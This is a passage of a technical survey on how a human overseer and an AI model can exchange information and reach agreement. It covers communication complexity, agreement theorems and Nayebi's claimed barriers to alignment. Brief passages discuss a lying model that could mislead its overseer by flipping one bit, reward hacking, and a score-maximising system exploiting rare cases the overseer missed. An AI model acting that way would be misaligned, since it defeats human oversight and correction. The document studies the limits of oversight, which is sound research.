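*Collaborative Prediction* uses a weaker condition than rectangle substitutes, called "weak learning". Whenever a rule that uses both parties' observations predicts better than a constant guess, some rule that uses only one party's observations must also do so, if only slightly, and this must hold for every possible distribution of cases. Linear rules of bounded size meet the condition. Two Bayesians with a correct common prior who reach agreement are therefore at least as accurate as the best such linear rule applied to their pooled observations, whatever the prior is. If they are predicting a quantity like (2x + y)/3, where each party knows one of the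 variables, the best linear rule gives the exact answer, so their agreed prediction must be exact too. In the switch example, the best linear rule always answers 1/2, so the result guarantees only that they do at least as well as that constant guess.

*No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) restates a 2012 result that exchanges of estimates always reach the true value if and only if the question is "separable". A question is not separable if, under some prior, all parties would always hold the same estimate even though the answer varied, as can happen with the switch question.

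Real parties can fail to pool their information even on separable questions. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested language models using only separable questions. The models received private signals and traded in groups of three on a market whose price served as a public estimate. The median probability given to the true outcome was almost 1 in the two easier settings, 0.73 in a harder one and 0.5 in the hardest, where traders had to reason through several layers of what the others knew. Letting the models post comments did not help. Models that were at the frontier in April 2026 did better in the other three settings but not in the hardest, where their prices were near 0.5 instead of confidently wrong like those of earlier models.

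### Agreeing on a bad action

In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues worked out how much value agreement can lose when the parties tell each other only which action they think is best. They compare this loss with the communication complexity (CC), the number of bits the best protocol would need for a bystander who hears only the transcript to choose well.

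In the worst-case example, scaled here to 32 numbers, the overseer and the model each hold a random number from 0 to 31. They must name the remainder when the sum is divided by 32. A right answer earns about 1, with a tiny bonus if that answer is 0, and a wrong answer earns 0. Whatever number a party holds, every remainder is equally likely, so both choose 0 for the bonus. They agree immediately, will never change their minds, and are right one time in 32. A bystander would need both numbers to work out the answer, at five bits each, so CC is 10. In general, the agreed action in such cases is worth only about 2^(−CC/2), which is 1/32 when CC is 10. An overseer who acts for herself needs only the model's five bits, since she already knows her own number.

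The result can't be worse than this when the agreement is lasting, as it is here. If payoffs are never negative and a protocol with CC bits could earn α, lasting agreement earns at least α·2^(−CC/2).

The proof uses a table with a row for each of the model's possible observations and a column for each of the overseer's. The good protocol cuts the table into K rectangles, with K at most 2^CC, and picks one action for each. Let V be the value of the agreed action. For each rectangle, let r be the part of V that comes from the full rows it touches, and let c be the part from the full columns. Neither party prefers any other action, so the good protocol earns at most r and at most c in that rectangle, and therefore at most √(rc). The rectangles cover the table exactly once, so the products rc add up to V². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the K square roots add up to at most √K·V. The good protocol's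 value α is therefore at most √K·V, which rearranges to the bound.

Lasting agreement can take a long time to reach. Suppose two parties each hold a number from 1 to 1,000. The numbers are either equal or adjacent, and the parties must decide which. Each equal pair is one and a half times as likely as each adjacent pair. A party with a number in the middle of the range has two possible neighbours and only one possible match, so it says "different", with 57% confidence. A party with 1 or 1,000 has only one possible neighbour, so it says "equal". Each round therefore shows the parties only whether someone holds a number at an end of the remaining range. If no one does, the range shrinks by one number at each end.

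If both parties hold the number 500, they say "different" 499 times before they both correctly say "equal". The average is about 250 rounds, and it grows in proportion to n when there are n possible numbers. Yet two bits are enough if each party says whether its number is odd or even, because the numbers are equal exactly when the answers match.

Bedaywi and colleagues also show that the earlier conditions for accurate agreement, rectangle substitutes and weak learning, imply that a short, good protocol exists. Under a version of weak learning for actions, whenever the best fixed action earns less than a perfect payoff, one party's evidence can improve on it by some minimum amount. Each round of stated actions therefore raises the expected payoff, which cannot exceed 1, so the number of rounds is limited. For example, if there are two possible actions and each round adds at least 0.05 until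 the payoff reaches 0.9, 18 rounds (36 bits) are enough.

A short protocol may exist even when exchanging preferred actions works badly. The odd-or-even and switch examples both have two-bit solutions, but exchanging preferred actions is slow in one and useless in the other. When agreement fails to inform the overseer, she may only need a different kind of message. The same work gives an algorithm for finding short protocols, but the parties must still carry them out.

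### Combining two estimates by a fixed rule

An overseer may not want a conversation at all. She could take one probability from the model, combine it with her own by a fixed rule, and act on the result. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that this is risky even when both parties are calibrated. Consider any rule that turns their probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. If it is never less accurate than the less accurate party, it must always follow the same party, except when the other is completely certain. (It may also break ties when the party it follows says exactly 1/2.)

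Their construction gives a small example with 18 equally likely cases. Each number in the middle columns is a party's probability of a fault.

| Number of cases | Overseer | Model | Fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 3/4 | No |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | Yes |
| 6 | 1 | 3/4 | Yes |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/3 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | Yes |
| 6 | 3/4 | 1 | Yes |

Both parties are calibrated. For example, when the overseer says 1/3, there is a fault in one case out of three. If each party answers "fault" whenever its probability is above 1/2, each makes three mistakes in 18 cases. Averaging the two probabilities and following the more confident party both lead to answering "fault" every time, so each rule makes four mistakes, one more than either party makes alone.

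The general proof works the same way. If a rule sometimes overrules the overseer, we can build a set of cases in which doing so is wrong. We can do the same if the rule sometimes overrules the model. The rule then does worse than both the overseer and the model on a mixture of the two sets.

Someone with a record of past cases would make no mistakes in this example, because the pair 1/3 and 3/4 always means "no fault". The overseer can use calibration to judge how far to trust each number by itself, but she needs to know what the pair means. A Bayesian with a correct common prior would already know this. Peng and colleagues identify two other ways to avoid the problem. The parties' errors may be independent, or the overseer may care about squared error, for which a simple average is never worse than the worse party.

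*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) reports that, under a weak form of the substitutes condition, someone who combines experts' one-time estimates without knowing how their evidence is related cannot guarantee a better result than picking an expert at random. The parties can do better by responding to each other. *Collaborative Prediction* gives a case where exchanging revised predictions would match the best pooled prediction, but no function of the two initial predictions can, even though all the best predictors are linear.

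### Which kind of evidence overseers and models have

How often an overseer's context and a model's expertise are substitutes is an open empirical question. They are likely to be substitutes when both judge the same thing from similar evidence. If a radiologist and a model read the same scan for a tumour, having either reading makes the other less valuable, and close agreement suggests that little information is missing.

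A model's general knowledge and an overseer's knowledge of her own situation can easily be complements. Suppose an overseer asks whether to run a clean-up script. The model knows that the script deletes old files, as one script in ten does. She knows that the folder holds the only copy of some old records, as one folder in ten does. The script does harm only if both are true, so each puts the risk at 10%. If she accepts risks below 20%, both say "run it". They would have said this whatever they had observed, so neither learns anything from the other's answer, and they continue to agree on an action that will destroy the records. Exchanging probabilities would have prevented this. A model that knew the script was harmless would have said 0%, so she could infer from an answer of 10% that the script deletes old files.

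Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) proved in *All Substitution Is Local* that consulting one source can reduce the value of another only if some result from the first would change the decision by itself.

Their numerical example can be read as a choice between treating fault A, treating fault B and leaving a machine alone. Test A partly identifies fault A, and test B does the same for fault B. When the machine is probably fine, test A cannot change the decision, but it raises the expected benefit of test B from 0.068 to 0.085, because ruling out fault A leaves a clearer choice between fault B and no fault. When the machine is probably faulty and the two faults are equally likely, either test can settle which fault to treat, so taking test A first cuts the expected benefit of test B from 2.5 to 0.09.

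The same two sources of evidence can be substitutes for one decision and complements for another. This makes it hard to justify a blanket assumption about overseers and models, such as the substitutes condition that *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) uses to guarantee good outcomes for a user who consults AI systems. It also means that when both parties have settled on an action and neither party's evidence alone could change it, any value left in their evidence comes from combining it.

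An overseer can look for that value by asking what facts about her situation would change the model's answer. In the script example, the model could reply that it would advise against running the script if the folder held the only copy of any old files. In the switch example, it could reply that the machine is on if the switch is down. Either reply gives her what she needs, even if the model has no information about her situation.

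## How many bits a question-and-answer exchange needs

An overseer can steer the conversation by asking the model what would change its answer, but not by exchanging estimates with it. In 1979 Andrew Yao introduced the standard way to measure how many bits such steering saves. He uses a table with a row for each observation the model might have, a column for each observation the overseer might have, and the correct answer in each entry. The two parties exchange bits until they can work out the correct answer for their pair of observations, and their protocol must be right for every entry in the table. They may compute as much as they like. The communication complexity of the question is the fewest bits any such protocol needs in the worst case.

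Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit per letter. At that rate, 20 bits take a few words to convey, and 500,000 bits take a book of about 170 pages.

### How much an answer can carry

Suppose the model's answers total b bits. The overseer chooses each question based on her own evidence and the answers so far, so once her evidence is fixed, the answers determine the whole conversation. There are at most 2^b possible strings of answers, so she can reach at most 2^b different conclusions. To pick out one case from N, she therefore needs at least log₂ N bits of answers. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,048,576 cases, however capable the model is.

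Guessing helps the overseer little if she has too few answers. Each string of b yes-or-no answers leads her to one guess, so she can guess right in at most 2^b of the N cases. If a million cases are equally likely and she gets ten answers, she will name the right case at most about 0.1% of the time.

A yes-or-no answer also carries at most one bit of information, and less if the overseer can predict it. If she is 99% sure that the model will say yes, its answer carries 0.08 bits on average. This measure ignores differences in computing power, as the standard mathematics of knowledge does. It therefore assigns zero bits to the answers of a model that has the same evidence as she does and is only better at computing. The limit of 2^b positions applies in that case too.

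### What asking saves

Suppose the model knows which of n components are faulty, and the overseer cares about only one component, but the model doesn't know which one that is. If n is 1,000,000, the overseer can name the component in 20 bits and the model can reply with one bit. Computer scientists call this the index problem.

If the model has to write its report before the overseer asks anything, the report needs n bits for her to be right about whichever component she cares about. With fewer bits, two different lists of faults would produce the same report, so for one of the lists she would be wrong about a component on which they differ.

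Allowing mistakes helps less than one might expect. The model could report on 800,000 components and leave her to guess the rest, which would make her wrong on 10% of all the components. If the components fail independently and each has a 50% chance of being faulty, no report with that error rate can be shorter than about 531,000 bits. Each component's status then contains one bit of information, and a guess that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The report must supply the other 0.53 bits for every component, and these amounts add up because the components are independent.

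So 21 bits of conversation replace a book. The saving depends on what the model knows about the overseer and how well it can summarise. If it knew that she was choosing among eight components, it could send those eight statuses without being asked. If only ten of the million components were faulty, it could list them in 200 bits. Asking helps most when the model has a lot of information that it cannot compress, and the overseer needs a small part that the model cannot predict.

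A cleverer protocol cannot always avoid the bits used to send the question, 20 in this example. In *NP-Hardness and Additive Inapproximability of Deterministic Communication Complexity*, Gaspers, He and Mackenzie (2025) use a version of the index problem in which the model holds q inputs and the overseer wants the answer to some harder question about one of them. She can send the number of that input, which takes log₂ q bits, and then they can run the best protocol for the harder question. No protocol uses fewer bits in total if every large part of the harder question's table is nearly as hard as the whole.

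The overseer can sometimes save bits by asking for several answers together. *Refuting the Direct Sum Conjecture for Total Functions in Deterministic Communication Complexity* (2024) proved that solving separate instances of a problem in one batch can take fewer bits than solving them one after another.

### Follow-up questions

In a diagnosis, the next question usually depends on the last answer. Suppose the overseer has a log with the result of every test on her machine, and the model knows which test to consult after each result. She reports the result of test 1, the model names the next test, she reports that result, and so on for k steps. At the end they want one bit, such as whether the last number is odd or even. This is the pointer-chasing problem. *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (Mao, Yang and Zhang, 2024) defines it with two lists of n numbers, each number between 1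 and n.

With a million tests, a million possible results and ten steps, each message takes 20 bits and the whole exchange takes about 200. If the rules allow only nine messages, the model can't wait for the last result before it answers. It can send the final bit for every result the overseer might report in an earlier message, but that takes a million bits. Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson proved that without randomness the parties cannot do much better. Mao and colleagues showed that parties who may use randomness and make occasional mistakes still need at least order n/k + k bits, where n is the number of tests and k is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, that is about 100,000 bits for a ten-step chain.

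The reason is the same as in the index problem. A party that speaks before it knows which entry of its list matters has to spread its message over all n entries, so a short message carries almost no information about the right one. Who speaks first therefore also matters, and *A Tight Lower Bound on Distributed Random Walk Computation* (2011) notes that even the full number of rounds is not enough if the party holding the first pointer cannot start.

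Making up for a missing round takes fewer bits when the chain is long. In Nisan and Wigderson's randomised protocol, the two parties start by sharing a random selection of 10n/k entries from each list. For a chain of 1,000 steps, that is 10,000 entries, or 200,000 bits from each party. The parties can skip a message if the chain passes through a shared entry, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 20,000.

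Using more than k rounds does not help much. *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (2025) proved that a randomised protocol with a constant chance of error needs at least order k·log(n/k) bits, however many rounds it uses. This is about 166 bits for the ten-step chain, again ignoring constants, so the obvious protocol is close to the best.

An overseer who sends a fixed questionnaire gets only one round of questions, because no question can depend on an earlier answer. If each step of her problem depends on the result of the previous one, a longer questionnaire is a poor substitute for a second round.

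### Confirming that nothing is wrong

Asking questions saves far fewer bits in set disjointness, where the overseer wants to know whether any of her planned components, the set U, are in the model's set of faults, F. This problem has no shortcut like the one for remainders.

To see why, consider only the cases in which she uses exactly the components that work. There are 2^n of these, one for each possible F, and the right answer in each is "no overlap". Suppose two of them, with different fault sets F and F′, produced the same transcript. The cases that share a transcript form a rectangle, so the parties would also produce it if the model held F while the overseer had planned around F′, or the other way round. Some component is in only one of the two sets, and an overseer who planned around the other set uses it. In one of the mixed cases, the parties therefore answer "no overlap" when she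 is about to use a faulty component. A protocol that is never wrong needs a different transcript for each of the 2^n cases, and hence at least n bits.

In the 1980s Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger proved that the parties need order n bits even if they may use randomness and sometimes be wrong. Razborov later found a simpler proof.

A more recent argument counts the information that the transcripts must reveal about each component. Suppose the transcripts looked alike whether a component was faulty but unused or working but used. By the rectangle property, they would then also look alike whether it was faulty and used or working and unused, and the parties would miss a real danger. The transcripts must therefore differ between the two harmless cases, so they reveal something about the component even when nothing is wrong with the plan. Because the parties cannot tell in advance which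 component might be the dangerous one, they have to reveal a little about all n, and the amounts add up. Mark Braverman and colleagues calculated the total as about 0.48n bits when the allowed error is very small, or 480,000 bits for a million components.

Reporting a problem takes far fewer bits, since 20 bits can identify one overlap. The argument about F and F′ also applies to written certificates, so a certificate of safety that the parties check without randomness must have at least n bits. This difference in length matters even more when the overseer cannot trust the model.

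The lower bound applies only when both sets may be large. If the overseer plans to use 30 of the million components, she can list them in 600 bits and the model can answer in one bit. Asking whether anything the model knows is a reason not to go ahead with anything she might do takes many bits, but she can reduce that number by settling her plans first.

Comparing two documents is an easier problem if the parties can use randomness. Suppose the overseer and the model each have a copy of a million-bit design and need to check whether the copies are identical. Without randomness, this also takes at least n bits for an n-bit design, by the same argument applied to the 2^n cases in which the copies match. With randomness, about 20 bits are enough. The parties toss a shared coin for each position to decide whether to include it. The model then sends one bit indicating whether its copy has an odd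 or even number of ones in the included positions, and the overseer compares that bit with the result for her own copy. If the copies are identical, the results always match. If the copies differ at some position, the coin toss for that position determines whether the results match, regardless of the tosses for the other positions, so the overseer notices a mismatch half the time. After 20 such tests, she misses a difference about once in a million times.

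The equality test works because a single random count can reveal a difference at any position. The lower bound for disjointness rules out any comparably short test for an overlap. An overseer can therefore confirm in a short exchange that she and the model have the same plan, but confirming that the plan avoids every problem the model can identify may take a much longer one.

### Settling for a good decision

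In Yao's setting the answer must be correct, but an overseer may accept a decision that is usually good. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* studies this case. Each party has at most n possible observations, there are m actions, and both parties know the probabilities and receive the same payoff. As before, CC is the number of bits the shortest protocol needs to reach an expected payoff of α.

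A short protocol may be hard to find even if one exists. A rule for sending a single bit splits the sender's possible observations into two groups, and with 1,000 observations there are 2^1000 ways to do that. Bedaywi and colleagues give an algorithm that avoids this search and designs a protocol with a payoff of at least α − δ, in time polynomial in n, m and 1/δ. The protocol can be long. It may use on the order of 4^CC/δ² bits, or m·2^CC/δ² if that is smaller. Neither bound depends on n.

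The method, called coarsening, starts by treating all cases as alike and giving each action a single average payoff across them. It then looks for a rectangle in which this average is badly wrong for some action, counting likely cases more heavily. It adds the rectangle's rows to a list of sets for the model and its columns to a list of sets for the overseer. Two cases then count as alike only if they belong to the same sets, and the algorithm recalculates the averages within each group. It repeats these steps until no rectangle has an error above a limit ε.

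Once the lists are complete, each party sends one bit for every set on its list, indicating whether its observation is in that set. Whoever decides then takes the action with the best average payoff across the observations consistent with those bits.

The earlier example with two numbers that are either equal or adjacent needs only one step. Across all cases, "equal" is right 43% of the time. It is always right when both numbers are odd, which happens in 21% of cases. Using the 43% average for those cases gives an error of 0.21 × 0.57, or 0.12, and no rectangle has a larger error. If the algorithm picks this rectangle, each list gains the set of odd numbers. Each party then says whether its number is odd, and they choose correctly every time.

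The lists stay short for the same reason that conversations between Aaronson's Bayesians do. Each new set raises the average squared payoff in the coarse table by at least a fixed multiple of ε². Payoffs are scaled so that this average cannot exceed 1, so the number of steps is at most of order 1/ε².

With ε set to δ/K, the parties' decisions earn at least α − δ. Here K is the number of rectangles into which the shortest protocol cuts the table, which is at most 2^CC. Replacing the true payoffs with the coarse averages changes that protocol's value by at most ε in each rectangle, so it still earns at least α − Kε, which equals α − δ. The parties' actual protocol does at least as well on the coarse payoffs, because those payoffs depend only on the sets that the parties report. It earns the same on the true payoffs, because each coarse payoff is the average of the true payoffs over its group.

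The guarantee is weak for any table small enough to write down. For a two-bit protocol and δ = 0.1, even the better of the two constants that Bedaywi and colleagues give allows about 5,000 sets for each party, whereas in a table with a trillion rows, the model could name its exact row in 40 bits. The algorithm may stop much sooner, as it does with the odd numbers. Running time is also a problem, because n is the number of possible observations. If the model holds 1,000 bits of evidence, n is 2^1000, and an algorithm that is polynomial in n would take too long to run. The theorem still shows that the length of an easily computed protocol need not grow with the amount the parties know.

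Each party in this protocol also sends its bits without using what the other has said. Bedaywi and colleagues leave open whether follow-up questions would do better.

### Finding a short conversation

If the parties require perfect decisions, they can't avoid the extra length unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that the two differ, but no one has proved it. If they differ, a polynomial-time algorithm that finds perfect protocols must sometimes return one with roughly 2^CC/4 bits.

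The proof turns conversations into colourings of a network. Each party receives a point in the network, and they must determine whether the two points are the same or neighbours. The equal-or-adjacent numbers are the special case in which the points form a line. If the network is coloured with q colours so that neighbours always differ, the overseer can send the colour of her point in log₂ q bits, rounded up, and the model can reply whether its own point has that colour. If it does, the points are the same.

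A perfect protocol also yields a colouring of the network, in which each point's colour is the transcript the parties would produce if both held that point. If two neighbours had the same colour, then by the rectangle property the parties would also produce that transcript when one held the first neighbour and the other held the second, and they would wrongly answer "same". A protocol with ℓ bits has at most 2^ℓ transcripts, so the colouring uses at most 2^ℓ colours.

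If a network can be coloured with 16 colours, five bits are enough for a perfect protocol. But unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always colour such networks with even 12,869 colours. A perfect 13-bit protocol would give a colouring with 8,192 colours, so any fast method for designing perfect protocols must sometimes use 14 bits or more. The construction relies on the two observations being closely related. Bedaywi and colleagues point out that it is an open question whether the extra length is also necessary when the observations are independent.

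Calculating how many bits a conversation needs is also hard. When Yao defined communication complexity, he asked how difficult it is to calculate from the full table of a function's values. Hirahara, Ilango and Loff (2025), in *Communication Complexity is NP-hard*, proved that a polynomial-time algorithm that always gives the exact number would imply P = NP. Gaspers and colleagues extended this result to estimates that may be off by any fixed number of bits, and to Yao's original rules, under which the parties alternate after every bit. Unless P = NP, an overseer deciding how much time to allow for questioning therefore has no fast, general method for calculating how many bits she needs, even if she knows everything the model might have observed.

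An intermediate version of the work by Gaspers and colleagues relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) solves the problem in time whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables. The current result on fixed errors still stands because it does not use the hypothesis. The refutation also does not make any real calculation faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

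### Hard cases and honest answers

Lower bounds describe either the worst case or an average over specified probabilities. Disjointness needs order n bits because some pairs of sets are hard, and an overseer's actual components and plans may not form such a pair. If faults are rare or tend to occur together, a short exchange may be enough. But unless the overseer knows that faults follow such a pattern, the protocol has to allow for the hard cases.

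The bounds also measure only the number of bits. The overseer may need a month to formulate a 20-bit question, and she may be unable to interpret a one-bit answer about a concept she lacks.

The lower bounds still hold when the model may lie, because a protocol that protects the overseer from a lying model must also work with an honest one. But the short protocols that give the upper bounds lose their guarantees. In the index problem, the model can mislead the overseer about the one component she cares about by changing a single bit.

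## Agreeing on many objectives without shared starting beliefs

An overseer must agree with a general-purpose model on many objectives, and the two may start from different probabilities. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026; first released in February 2025) addresses both complications together. It draws unusually broad conclusions, including that encoding all human values is intractable and that reward hacking (earning a high score through behaviour the system's designers did not want) is inevitable.

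The framework has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective has its own list of at most D possible states and its own function f, which gives every state a score between 0 and 1. For a chatbot, the objectives might be helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy, and the states would be the situations in which it may have to act. The agents have different evidence and priors. They exchange estimates until, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two estimates are within ε of each other with probability greater than 1−δ. All agents are honest and, in the main results, have unlimited computing power. Nayebi chose these favourable conditions, reasoning that if agreement is hard to reach here, it will be at least as hard for real people and systems.

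All the agents score states with the same function. They can disagree about how likely a harmful state is, but the framework covers disagreement about what counts as harm only if the states include facts about what people mean by harm.

### How far apart two priors are

The framework measures disagreement between priors with a quantity that Ziv Hellman introduced in 2013. The prior distance, ν, is the smallest total change that would bring two priors, P₁ and P₂, to a single prior p:

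ν = min over p of Σ |P₁(s) − p(s)| + Σ |P₂(s) − p(s)|,

where both sums run over all states s. If each party has one definite prior, ν is just the sum of the absolute differences between them. Suppose the overseer starts with a 10% probability of a fault and the model with 50%. They differ by 0.4 on "fault" and by 0.4 on "no fault", so ν is 0.8. Identical priors have a distance of 0, and the largest possible distance is 2.

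Because scores lie between 0 and 1, two parties' estimates differ by at most ν/2 before they see any evidence. The gap may be much smaller. For example, if the parties disagree only about which of two harmless faults is more likely, their estimates of harm are the same however large ν is.

### Building a common prior

For each objective, the agents in Nayebi's algorithm first exchange messages until a single prior could account for all their current posteriors. They then run an ordinary agreement protocol as if they had always shared that prior.

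Talking can produce a common prior, as the earlier example of a single component shows. The component is either faulty or working, and either used or unused. Suppose the model thinks that a faulty component is three times as likely to be used as unused, but that a working one is equally likely to be either. The overseer thinks that use has no bearing on faults. No common prior fits both opinions. The model, which can see the fault, then announces that the component is faulty. The overseer already knew whether she would use it, so she now knows the exact state, and her opinion about use and faults no longer restricts which priors they could share. Any prior that matches the model's remaining opinions can serve as a common prior. The announcement has removed the uncertainty over which the two original priors conflicted, without reconciling the priors themselves.

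A partition of D states can split at most D − 1 times, so the partitions of N agents can split at most N(D − 1) times in total. Nayebi argues that as long as the agents disagree, some cell splits at least once in every O(N) messages. The agents therefore have a common prior after O(N²D) messages.

For the agreement stage, Aaronson's result for more than two agents gives a bound of order N³/(δε)² when messages have to travel around a ring. That result covers one pair at a time. To cover all pairs together, the proof divides δ by N², which raises the bound to N⁷/(δε)². Covering all M objectives means dividing δ by M as well and repeating the whole process M times. The total number of messages is

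O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)).

The bound is the same if each message is only "high", "medium" or "low". For one overseer, one model, one objective with a million states, and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 5.3 million messages, ignoring constants. About 4 million of these are for finding a common prior. Most of the rest are there because the bound allows for many agents, since Aaronson's bound for two parties who share a prior is 1,000 messages.

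The argument for the first stage wrongly assumes that disagreement always leads to a message that surprises someone. Parties who start at 10% and 50% with no evidence just keep repeating those numbers. No announcement splits a cell, so the search for a common prior never ends.

Private evidence does not always help. In the earlier switch example, suppose the model's prior makes the machine 80% likely to be on under either wiring, while the overseer's prior makes all four combinations equally likely. Whatever they observe, the model reports 0.8 and the overseer reports 0.5 in every round, although together they have enough evidence to know the answer. They would agree at once, without needing a common prior, if they reported the wiring and the switch position instead of their estimates.

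### Lower bounds for one overseer and one model

There are three lower bounds on the number of bits, and the larger ones cover fewer protocols. The last column of the table gives each bound for one overseer, one model and one objective, with ε = 0.01, ν = 0.8 and a million states. Constants are omitted, and the two parties count as one pair.

| Protocols covered | Lower bound | Bits for one pair |
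|---|---|---|
| All | MN² log(1/ε) | About 7 |
| "Smooth" protocols | MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) | About 7 |
| Protocols with gradual messages that first establish a common prior | MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) | About 800,000 |

In the extended version, Nayebi (2025) proves the general bound by extending Aaronson's example of a sum of two numbers to N agents who each hold one number. These agents have a common prior, so the bound does not show how much harder it is to agree when starting beliefs differ.

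Seven bits is very little. A hundred unrelated objectives would need about 660 bits, or a paragraph of English, and a million would need 6.6 million bits, or about 13 books. The bits add up like this only if the objectives are unrelated. If one fact about the overseer's situation affects fifty objectives, a single message about it can serve all fifty.

Nayebi calls a protocol smooth if the agents' full probability distributions end up closer together than their priors were, by a margin that depends on δ. This is a stronger condition than agreement, because two agents can give the same estimate of f while disagreeing about almost everything else. Nayebi describes the resulting bound as a strict improvement, but ν is at most 1 in the theorem, so the bound improves by at most one bit per pair and objective, before constants, and its order of growth is the same as in the general bound.

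The size of the state space matters only in the bound with the factor D. That bound covers protocols with a "bounded Bayes factor", in which a message of b bits can change the odds between any two states by at most a factor of β^b. With β = 3, one bit can raise a 10% probability of a fault to at most 25%, and two bits can raise it to at most 50%. No message may rule out a state completely, so even an honest model may say "component 17 is faulty" only if there is some chance that it would say so when the component was working. Nayebi argues that the condition is realistic because people and machines usually update their beliefs gradually.

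However, gradual messages alone do not make the exchange long. Suppose the states are numbered from 1 to 1,000,000, and the model can see which of the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on contains the true state. The overseer can see which pair contains it when the pairs are instead 2–3, 4–5 and so on, with 1 and 1,000,000 each in a group alone. This meets the theorem's conditions on what the parties know at the start. Each party can name its group in 19 bits. If each replaces the name with a random one with probability 1/1,000, the messages stay within the limit for β = 3, since 3¹⁹ is over a billion. Unless their priors are extremely lopsided, at least 99.8% of the time both parties are nearly certain of the true state after 38 bits, and so they agree on any objective.

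The theorem rules out this shortcut because it also requires the parties to reach agreement through a common prior, using a set of equations that their beliefs must satisfy. An overseer has no obvious reason to do this. To find out whether a plan is safe, she can ask what the model has observed without first agreeing on the prior probability of each of a million situations.

### Counting pairs of agents

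The factor N² comes from adding up the communication needed for each pair of agents. But one message can serve many pairs, as it does in the case the proof uses.

Suppose 1,000 agents each hold a number and want to agree on the sum to within 0.01. Counting by pairs gives 499,500 pairs at 6.64 bits each, or about 3.3 million bits. One agent can instead act as a hub. The other 999 each send it their number, rounded to 7 bits, and it sends each of them the total of all 1,000 rounded numbers, which fits in 17 bits. Each agent then corrects the total for the rounding of its own number, so any two estimates differ by less than 0.01. This takes 999 × 24 bits, or just under 24,000. If every agent can hear every message, as the framework allows, 7,000 bits are enough without a hub.

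The gap between the hub method and counting by pairs grows with the number of agents, so a constant factor cannot close it. With 10,000 agents, the hub method takes about 280,000 bits, while counting by pairs gives 332 million. With N agents, the hub method needs on the order of N log(N/ε) bits. The sum in the proof also ranges over a width of N/2, although the framework limits objectives to scores between 0 and 1. Scaling the sum down to that range makes agreement easier still.

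The proof therefore does not establish the factor N². The sum does not require it, though some other objective might. With a single overseer questioning a single model, there is only one pair, so the correction changes nothing. It matters more for proposals to have many people supervise many AI systems, where the general bound would grow by a larger amount with each new participant. In a summary of the work, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, Nayebi (2025) already plays down this factor because AI systems need to agree with people but not necessarily with each other. This reduces N² to N and leaves the number of objectives as the main obstacle.

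### What the theorems imply for alignment

The claim that encoding all human values is intractable depends on M, the number of objectives, being enormous, because the resources needed for agreement grow in proportion to M. Nayebi's worst case has a separate objective for every state of the world, and the number of states may grow exponentially with the length of their description. The theorem takes M as given, and whether human values require that many objectives is an empirical question. If people's judgements about millions of situations follow from a few thousand considerations, M may be only a few thousand.

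A reader of the summary objected that a model could learn most of what it needs about human values from its training text, and would then need only a short pointer to the right part. Nayebi replied that the bound applies wherever the bits come from. The reader accepted this but pointed out that 30 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) contain about 10¹⁵ bits, so some bits are far easier to obtain than others. At 7 bits per objective, that would meet the lower bound for more than 100 trillion objectives. The bound therefore gives no reason to think the text contains too little information, though this does not show that it contains the right information.

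The claim about reward hacking has a weaker basis. It relies mainly on a theorem about agents who work out what to say by sampling imagined states, as Aaronson's simulated Bayesians do. If two agents' priors differ by ν, mostly over one rare state, they may need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can start talking. If ν is about e^(−D), that number grows exponentially with D.

However, the proof also sets ε to ν/8. With only 100 states, the agents would have to agree to within about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵, although their priors alone could never make them differ by more than 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If an overseer accepts ε = 0.01, the same construction gives ν = 0.08 and a bound of about a dozen samples. Nayebi also extends the claim to agents with unlimited computing power, but that version uses the bound with the factor D, so it covers only the protocols that go through a common prior.

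Nayebi illustrates the effect of limited computation with two agents who share a prior and need to agree only to within 1/2, half the time. The number of steps he gives has about 19 trillion digits, whereas Aaronson's figure for the same tolerances has about 11,000 digits. Both are step counts for particular simulations, and neither proves that agreement must take many steps.

The framework also contains nothing that pursues a reward. Its agents only try to agree on expected scores, and a disaster with a probability of one in a million changes an expected score by at most a millionth. Two parties can therefore agree closely, with little effort, without either noticing the disaster. This is dangerous for an overseer because a system trained to maximise the score might find the case she missed, although the theorems do not show that it will.

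The advice to concentrate on safety-critical cases is easier to defend, partly because it does not depend on the formal framework. If a failure occurs in one situation in a million, an overseer who picks situations at random must check about three million to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If she knows that it occurs only within a group that makes up one situation in ten thousand, she can sample from that group, where the failure rate is one in a hundred, and needs only about 300. But she has to know which group to sample. The model may be better than she is at predicting where it is likely to fail, and the framework assumes that it will tell her.

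## Exchanging arguments: inquiry dialogues and their guarantees

In the switch example, the overseer knows that the switch is up and the model knows that up means on. If they exchange only estimates, both keep saying 1/2. If the model gives a reason ("the machine is on if the switch is up"), the overseer can complete the argument herself. Researchers in formal argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how arguments and counterarguments interact, have designed dialogues in which two parties build arguments together. They have proved that, under certain conditions, the parties reach the same conclusion as they would by pooling all their beliefs.

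### Types of dialogue

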